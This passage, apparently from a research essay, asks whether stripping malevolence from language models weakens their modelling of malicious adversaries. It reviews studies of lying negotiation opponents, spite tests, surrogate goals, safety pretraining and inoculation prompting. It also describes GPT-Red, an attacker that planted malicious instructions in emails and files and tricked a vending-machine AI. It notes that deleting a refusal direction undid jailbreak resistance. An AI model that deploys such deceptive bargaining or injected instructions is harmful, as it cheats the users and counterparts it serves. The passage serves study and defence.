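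Opponents who want to wreck the negotiation are closer to malevolence. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated an earlier experiment in which six parties negotiate over a building project. Some agents had instructions to prevent any deal, and they made the group's results worse. The experiment measured deals rather than forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the other parties noticed the sabotage. The researchers also found that comparisons between models changed across versions of the game, which is a reason not to rank models on a single negotiation test.

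### Opponents who lie for profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) created opponents whose only goal was profit, without telling them which tricks to use. An automated search produced variations of the opponent's instructions, played each against a fixed target model, and kept the ones that earned the most.

In one of the four games, two players divided 100, and each had costs of 30. A deal left 40 to share, and both players got zero if they made no deal. Before the search, the opponents made an average profit of between 20 and 22, about half of the 40. Afterwards they made between 39 and 65, depending on the target. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B lost an average of 25 per game, which means it typically accepted 5 out of 100 when its costs were 30. GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13.1. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.2 made no deal in about a third of its games and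 lost about 20 in each of the others.

The opponents mostly used ordinary bargaining tactics, such as urgency and invented constraints, but some told bolder lies. One told the target that a player's profit was the total minus its share, so a smaller share was better. In an auction, another posed as an official and announced that the system would reduce any bid above 3 to zero. A third claimed the target was taking a test that penalized haggling.

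These targets did misread their opponents, since they believed people who had an obvious reason to lie. But they could have avoided the loss without understanding them. They knew their own costs, and comparing those costs with the offer would have shown that walking away was better.

The models also seem to have had the relevant knowledge. GPT-5.2 played the opponent in every game, so when it was also the target, it lost to lies told by another copy of itself. The opponent had an advantage because a search had selected the best lies, but the target can't have been entirely ignorant of such methods.

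Wang and colleagues then showed each target model its worst games and had it write a short list of rules for itself. With these rules in its instructions, GPT-OSS-120B went from losing 25 to gaining 7 against the same opponent, and GPT-5.2 went from losing 13.1 to gaining 9.3. Both gains are less than half of the 20 that an equal split would give. Early results suggest that the rules also work against most, but not all, newly optimized opponents.

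None of these opponents was malevolent. They had no interest in the target's losses except as a source of profit, but they still did a lot of damage. A firm rule against accepting any deal worse than no deal might prevent more losses for the hospital's purchasing agent than a better understanding of sadism would.

### Training an agent to retaliate

Prompts can fix particular mistakes, but a developer may want an agent that cooperates by default and also resists exploitation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used several games to train models to do both. In the richest game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message and then proposes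 how many coins they should get. If the requests total more than ten, the players split the coins in proportion to their requests.

Over many rounds, both players earn the most by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more. Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model greedy instead, because each learned to maximize its own reward. Piche and colleagues compared these agents with cooperative ones, which they had trained to maximize the total for both players, and with agents trained by a method called Advantage Alignment:

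| Agent | Opponent | Agent's average | Opponent's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The purely cooperative agent does very well with agents like itself but terribly against a greedy opponent, which matches the popular fear about benevolent AI. The Advantage Alignment agent gives up some of the gains from cooperation but loses much less to greedy opponents. It also exploits unconditional cooperators to some extent.

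Leaving out some discounting, the method reinforces each move according to this sum:

own gain + β × (own recent gains) × (other player's gain)

Here a gain means doing better than expected, and β is a positive number set by the researchers. Training reinforces moves that help the other player when the agent has done well recently, and moves that hurt the other player when it has done badly, because the second term then changes sign. The agent learns to punish greed and then forgive. In one game, it punished a greedy opponent in round 7 and, after the opponent changed its behavior, was cooperating again by round 9.

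That second term looks much like a spite weight that switches on after bad treatment. Piche and colleagues derived it from the agent's own long-term interest, so the punishment is meant to influence the opponent. But Macé and colleagues warn that training with several agents may produce a system that wants to harm defectors for its own satisfaction. Piche and colleagues didn't test for this. An agent that still punished in a final round, when punishment could no longer influence anyone, would give some reason to suspect vengefulness.

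They also trained a greedy agent to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which was using little reasoning. The agent learned to make false claims, such as that scissors beats rock and it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with them. The model surely knows the rules of rock, paper, scissors, and each round ended by revealing both hands, so it had plenty of evidence that its opponent lied but failed to use it. When the researchers trained a greedy agent against an Advantage Alignment agent, the greedy agent learned to cooperate because exploitation didn't benefit it.

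The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and an attempt with a different model, Olmo 3, failed completely. Even so, the successful runs are good evidence that an agent doesn't have to be greedy by default to protect itself from greedy opponents.

### Redirecting threats

Another way to make extortion less harmful when negotiation fails is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal added so that others will threaten it instead of something the agent's user really cares about. The hospital could instruct its purchasing agent to treat the supplier burning $10,000 of its own money as seriously as the supplier canceling the orders. Canceling also costs the supplier $10,000, so the two threats are equally expensive to carry out and equally likely to work. If the agent refuses and the supplier burns the money, the hospital loses nothing.

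This would make some forecasting errors much less harmful. In the threat example, a model that puts the chance of execution at 10 percent when the true chance is 60 percent refuses and loses 6 on average. With a surrogate threat, it still refuses, but the person it represents is not harmed. A model that overestimates the threat is not protected, because it still gives in and loses 4.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. They wanted the models to give in to the first two equally often and to ignore the third.

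Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. A three-step method did much better:

1. Ask the model whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, have the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat in a separate conversation.
3. Ask for a response to the rewritten threat in a third conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

The last separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in, and extortionists would then go back to real threats. Fine-tuning matched the responses about as well as the three-step method but had more side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, fine-tuning changed the model's choices by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 with the other method. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may follow a plain prompt better.

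In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to add instructions against it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people in the training text rarely make pointless threats, so a strange threat usually means the target has some reason to fear it. If so, the models had learned a reasonable expectation about threats but misjudged the harm, rather than the opponent's motive, because they didn't check whether the threatened act would hurt anyone.

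Surrogate goals work only against extortionists. Oesterheld and colleagues define a threat as a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in, but a sadist wants the harm itself. In the threat example, burning money would give a sadist with α = 0.5 no pleasure and a payoff of −1, while hurting the hospital would give a payoff of 4. The sadist would ignore the surrogate goal and cancel the orders, so the hospital would still need its backup supplier.

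## How to test for the loss and how to avoid it

The missing before-and-after experiment would be feasible on an open model, and most of its parts already exist:

1. Measure how much the model will pay to hurt others.
2. Make two altered copies, using the same method. Remove malevolence from one and an unrelated trait from the other.
3. Measure spite again to confirm that the removal worked.
4. Test all three models for knowledge, portrayal, expectation and willingness loss.
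5. Briefly retrain the altered copies and see which abilities return.

### Measuring the model's own spite

The simplest test lets a model spend its own tokens to destroy another player's, with nothing in return. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), human participants could spend up to 20 of their 40 tokens, and each token they spent took five from another person. An agent would choose to do this only if its spite weight α is above 0.2. Varying the number of tokens destroyed narrows the estimate of α. A model that still spends tokens when each one destroys only two of the other player's has an α above 0.5.

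Spite can be conditional, so the test also needs a version with provocation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes one. The model gives its partner 50 points, the partner gives nothing back, and the model may then give up 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's, the same rate as in the unprovoked version. The game ends there, so punishment can't improve the partner's behavior. A model that removes points only after provocation looks vengeful, although it might be copying a human norm about fairness.

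Apparent spite can have other causes. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower the score of an opponent that had just made an aggressive move, which could be revenge or a wish to finish ahead. The agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) sometimes punished the most generous players, starting in the first round. How much punishment an agent received had almost no bearing on how much it dealt out next, so the punishment looks more like a habit than a motive. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' preferences from their choices in allocation games. Fitting a single spite weight, α, to many such choices would show whether the model has a stable one.

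Many assistants probably show no malevolence, which leaves nothing to remove. *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) turned down three internal features linked to manipulation and callousness in Llama-3.3-70B. The model's score for enjoying others' suffering was already near the scale's minimum of 1, and it fell only from 1.25 to 1.17. Its score for reading other people's emotions rose from 3.92 to 4.42 out of 5, but that score comes from the model's rating of its own ability, not from a test. The share of plainly unjustified harms that the model endorsed rose from 20 to 40 percent.

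Researchers could instead start with a model they have deliberately trained to be spiteful. The result would be weaker evidence about malevolence learned in pretraining, which is probably harder to separate from everything else the model has learned.

### The control and the nearest existing experiment

The control matters because almost any narrow fine-tuning can make a model's characters cruder, as training on harmless code did in Costa and Vicente's work. The unrelated trait could be a taste for formal language, removed strongly enough to disturb the model's predictions of ordinary text as much as removing malevolence does. All three models should also be tested on predicting ordinary counterparts. There is evidence of a specific loss if removing malevolence harms predictions about malicious counterparts more than predictions about ordinary ones, and by a wider margin than in the control.

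Sun and Zhang (2026) came closest to this design in *Persona Vectors in Games*, though they studied altruism instead of malice. They derived one direction for Qwen 2.5-7B's own altruism and another for its expectation that others would be altruistic. Steering along the first raised the model's gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. They then reversed the roles and asked the model how much the other player would give. Steering along the expectation direction changed these forecasts more than steering along the altruism direction did, and more reliably changed them as intended.

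This suggests that a developer can change a model's generosity without changing its expectations of other players by the same amount. But the other players were imaginary, so there was no real behavior to check its forecasts against. Steering away from altruism also had weak and erratic effects, and when strong, it made the model offer more money in two games.

Their results also show why step 3 should rely on choices. Steering toward forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving, but in several games it acted less forgiving.

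### A test for each loss

| Loss | Possible test | Result that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Recognize and explain extortion, revenge and sadism | Errors remain when the model can't refuse |
| Portrayal | Play the villains and paragons of Moral RolePlay | Villains get worse and paragons don't |
| Expectation | Forecast the choices of agents with a known α | Correct ranking, wrong probabilities |
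| Willingness | Answer Campbell and colleagues' defensive security requests | Refusals that disappear after rewording |

To test how well a model forecasts an adversary's behavior, researchers need counterparts whose motives they know. *The Morality Game* (2026) presents a platform on which researchers can set the parameters of an artificial player's utility function. In one illustration, a bot chooses an option that gives it 1 more and leaves its partner with 8 less. A purely selfish bot would do the same, so a test of spite also needs choices where the bot must give up some of its own payoff to hurt someone. The test should also include polite sadists and rude extortionists, because otherwise a model could score well by responding to manners rather than motives.

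*M3-BENCH* (2026) offers an easier measure. A judge reads a model's reasons for a move and separately rates the model's intent to punish and its attention to the opponent's strategy. These ratings can supplement forecasts but not replace them, because a model can discuss an opponent at length and still be wrong about it.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) provides a useful test of what a model expects without prompting. In the test story, an insurance employee learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. Between 8.5 and 16.3 percent of human participants, depending on the version, suggested that the employee wanted to harm or embarrass the colleagues. At most 1 percent of Gemma 4 12B's answers suggested this. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, that share rose to between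 55 and 93 percent.

So the model can represent malice but rarely infers it without a stated reason, which is consistent with expectation loss. It is unclear whether the model or the people had the better estimate, because a fictional employee has no true motive. The results also don't show that alignment training caused the difference, because the comparison with the untuned model was uninformative.

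Wu and Shi also used probes to read the motives from the model's internal state in a similar story about a doctor. The internal reading for intent to harm was about as low as the model's stated rating. The model apparently wasn't detecting more malice than it reported, so training it to answer more frankly wouldn't help. Running the same comparison before and after removing malevolence would show whether the model had stopped detecting malice or had only stopped reporting it.

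### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a model meets 100 counterparts, ten of them malicious, and estimates the probability that each one is malicious. To compute accuracy, we count any probability above 0.5 as a prediction of malice. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the true value, which is 1 for a malicious counterpart and 0 for any other. A lower score is better.

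| Model | Malicious counterparts | Others | Accuracy | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before removal | 0.8 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.006 |
| After removal | 0.3 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.049 |
| Suspicious | 0.95 | 0.7 | 10% | 0.441 |
| Same guess for everyone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.090 |

After removal, the score is (10 × 0.7² + 90 × 0.02²) / 100 = 0.049. The error is about eight times as large as before, while accuracy has fallen by only ten points, to 90 percent. The model misses all ten malicious counterparts, and a program that always answered "harmless" would be just as accurate.

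The altered model still gives every malicious counterpart a higher probability than every harmless one. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 would catch all ten with no false alarms, so this is expectation loss, and recalibration might repair it. The model that assigns 0.1 to everyone has the same accuracy, but no cutoff would separate the two groups because every counterpart gets the same probability.

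Counting how many malicious agents a model catches has the opposite bias, because it favors a model that suspects everyone. The suspicious model catches all ten but also accuses all 90 others, and its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. An evaluator therefore needs the Brier score, the ranking, and separate results for malicious and harmless counterparts.

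The control result belongs in the same table as the result for removing malevolence. If removing the taste for formal language raised the score from 0.006 to 0.030, more than half of the apparent damage from removing malevolence would come from the editing method.

### Deleted or suppressed

Brief retraining can help distinguish a deleted ability from a suppressed one, because a model should recover a suppressed ability faster than it would learn a new one. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in networks that learned an artificial grammar and then lost some of its rules through fine-tuning. At most levels of the grammar, the networks initially relearned the missing rules much faster than an untrained network learned them, but this advantage disappeared after much longer fine-tuning.

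Ideally, the model with malevolence removed would be compared with one that never saw malicious text. If both need the same amount of further training to model malicious adversaries, the first has probably lost the ability.

The result of a retraining test can depend on the text used. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless sentences with the same structure as the forgotten material brought it back more readily than sentences on the same topic. With one unlearning method, text on the same topic recovered nothing, even after many steps. An evaluator who retrained a model only on essays about extortion might wrongly conclude that its knowledge had been deleted. Evaluators should try threats, bargaining dialogues and neutral sentences of the same form.

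### Training on choices

If the test found damage, a developer would want to remove the motive without impairing the model's understanding of malicious people. One option is to train the model only on what to choose, without teaching it anything about what cruelty is. The training examples would be games in which a spiteful agent would give up some of its own payoff to hurt someone, and the correct answer would always be the choice of an agent with α = 0.

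Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested a version of this method. They solved economic games for two utility functions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting choices and the reasoning behind them. One function was purely self-interested (α = 0), and the other also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A small set of examples changed the models' behavior well beyond those games. When told to compete on price, the self-interested model charged what economic theory predicts for competing sellers, and the moral model charged significantly less.

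This is evidence that the method can change a model's motives, but they weren't trying to remove spite, so it isn't evidence that the method preserves adversary modeling. The main danger is that the model learns that players in general choose kindly. A developer could guard against this by adding training rounds where the model first predicts a spiteful player's choice and then makes a different one itself. Lu and colleagues also asked models what they believed the other player would do, and repeating that question after training would show whether the model had started to expect kindness from others.

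### Keeping malicious text and labeling it

Another approach leaves malicious text in the training data but marks it or rewrites it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web data. They then fine-tuned each model on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

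| Pretraining data | Success of harmful requests |
| --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags | 8.4% |

The tags are special markers scattered through harmful passages. As the model writes, a search procedure discards continuations that seem likely to lead to a tag. Adding tags only after pretraining worked much worse, with about 30 percent of requests succeeding.

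So filtering alone made the model easier to misuse, perhaps because it had never learned what harmful requests look like. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, likewise found that training only on safe text produced the least safe model before any fine-tuning. That model answered 6.0 percent of trivia questions correctly, while one that saw rewritten and tagged material from the start answered 12.7 percent. Their average scores across all ability tests, however, differed by only about one point. Introducing this material early also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's internal representations, which should help it recognize malice.

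Rewriting can remove detail about perpetrators, and these tests can't detect that loss. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child that people once did very hurtful things. The child asks why, and the parent mentions racism and a lack of understanding. A model can learn from this that lynching was terrible, but not much about what the perpetrators wanted or how they acted. Predicting an extortionist requires that kind of detail, so labeling the original text is probably better for adversary modeling than softening it.

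*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) kept the text of harmful documents unchanged and inserted short first-person comments into about 10 percent of all documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful. In the comments, an assistant character judged what it had just read by a written set of values. The model could therefore learn what people do from the documents and what the assistant thinks of it from the comments. In 3-billion-parameter models, adding comments from the start reduced misaligned choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Every version with comments also resisted jailbreaks better than a model trained without the harmful documents.

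In a smaller experiment, the model learned from the comments but not from the harmful documents, and most of the improvement in following the written values disappeared. Learning to predict harmful text seems to have helped the model learn good values.

But deleting the model's refusal direction destroyed the resistance to jailbreaks, and the models with comments lost the most. Minder and colleagues suggest that a clearer internal representation of harm may be easier for an attacker to find and reverse. They didn't test how well any of the models predict malicious people.

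### What labels and lessons do to the learner

Text about malice can change a model's conduct, as the antisocial documents in *Social Priors* did. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect in 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems, at about 1 percent of the training data, raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent in the situations those documents covered and had no effect in others. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31 percent. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, without filtering, lowered it to 9 percent.

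The harm from bad examples was therefore small compared with the benefit from good ones, and after identical further training, the model with extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary model. The examples were about AI systems, so stories of human cruelty may have a different effect. Training on the good examples lowered scores on general ability tests by at most 4 percentage points.

Labels can also confine a bad trait during fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes placing an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each bad training example, which turns the bad answer into a role. When the instruction was removed after training, the model showed almost none of the broad misconduct that such examples usually cause, though it still learned the narrow behavior they taught.

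The model still has the trait, however, and the trait becomes tied to the label, so anyone who types similar words may bring it back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the words with an invented token, learned from about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait, and then leaves that token out of the model that users get. This removes the obvious way to trigger the trait. It may also cause portrayal loss, because the hospital's purchasing agent could no longer call up the malicious character to rehearse a dispute.

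### Hostile opponents in training

A model can also learn about adversaries by playing against them. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league that included "exploiter" agents. These were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents so that further training could fix them. Old opponents stayed in the league so that the main agents wouldn't lose the ability to beat them.

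In experiments reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), league training made agents harder to exploit, but a new opponent trained against any one fixed agent eventually beat it more than half the time. The mix of opponents also matters. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a card-game agent given more practice against fixed outside opponents became the best at beating four outsiders, including two language models, but one of the weakest against other trained agents.

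A league of opponents that only try to win would therefore prepare a model poorly for a sadist, so the developer would have to include some that give up their own payoff to cause harm. The league needs honest opponents just as much. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker sometimes has to make a harmless request look harmful, because a defender that met only attacks could win by refusing everything. That defender would resemble the suspicious model with a Brier score of 0.441.

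In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used this approach at OpenAI on a very large scale. Their attacker, also called GPT-Red, learned to hide malicious instructions in emails, web pages and files that other models read while working. The researchers rewarded it for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained it against many.

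OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a later exercise with unfamiliar scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 percent of its attempts against that model. The defender never had to become malicious, because a separate model produced the attacks. But a defender can resist attacks without predicting the attacker, for example by learning to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. Training GPT-Red also took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

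### A separate adversary simulator

The hospital could go further and use two separate systems. A simulator would model the supplier and forecast its next move. The purchasing agent, which has no malevolence, would read the forecast and decide what to do. Developers could then train the agent's character as heavily as they liked without damaging the simulator. GPT-Red shows that a specialized adversary is possible, but OpenAI uses it for training and testing, not as a live adviser.

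Keeping such a simulator is dangerous because anyone who stole it would have a capable attacker. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers in the same scenarios. It also tricked an AI that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting an item's price to 50 cents and canceling another customer's order.

The hospital doesn't need a model as strong as GPT-Red. GPT-Red was rewarded for winning, so its choices show what a very skilled attacker could do, whereas a real supplier may be clumsy or bluffing. A simulator trained to minimize its Brier score on past disputes would not be rewarded for a successful attack. It could also have no access to email or payments and return only probabilities for a list of possible moves. Restricting it to a list would make it much less useful to a thief, but the list might omit the move the supplier actually makes.

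The purchasing agent must also act on the simulator's advice. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its own forecasts, so a developer would have to test the agent and the simulator together.
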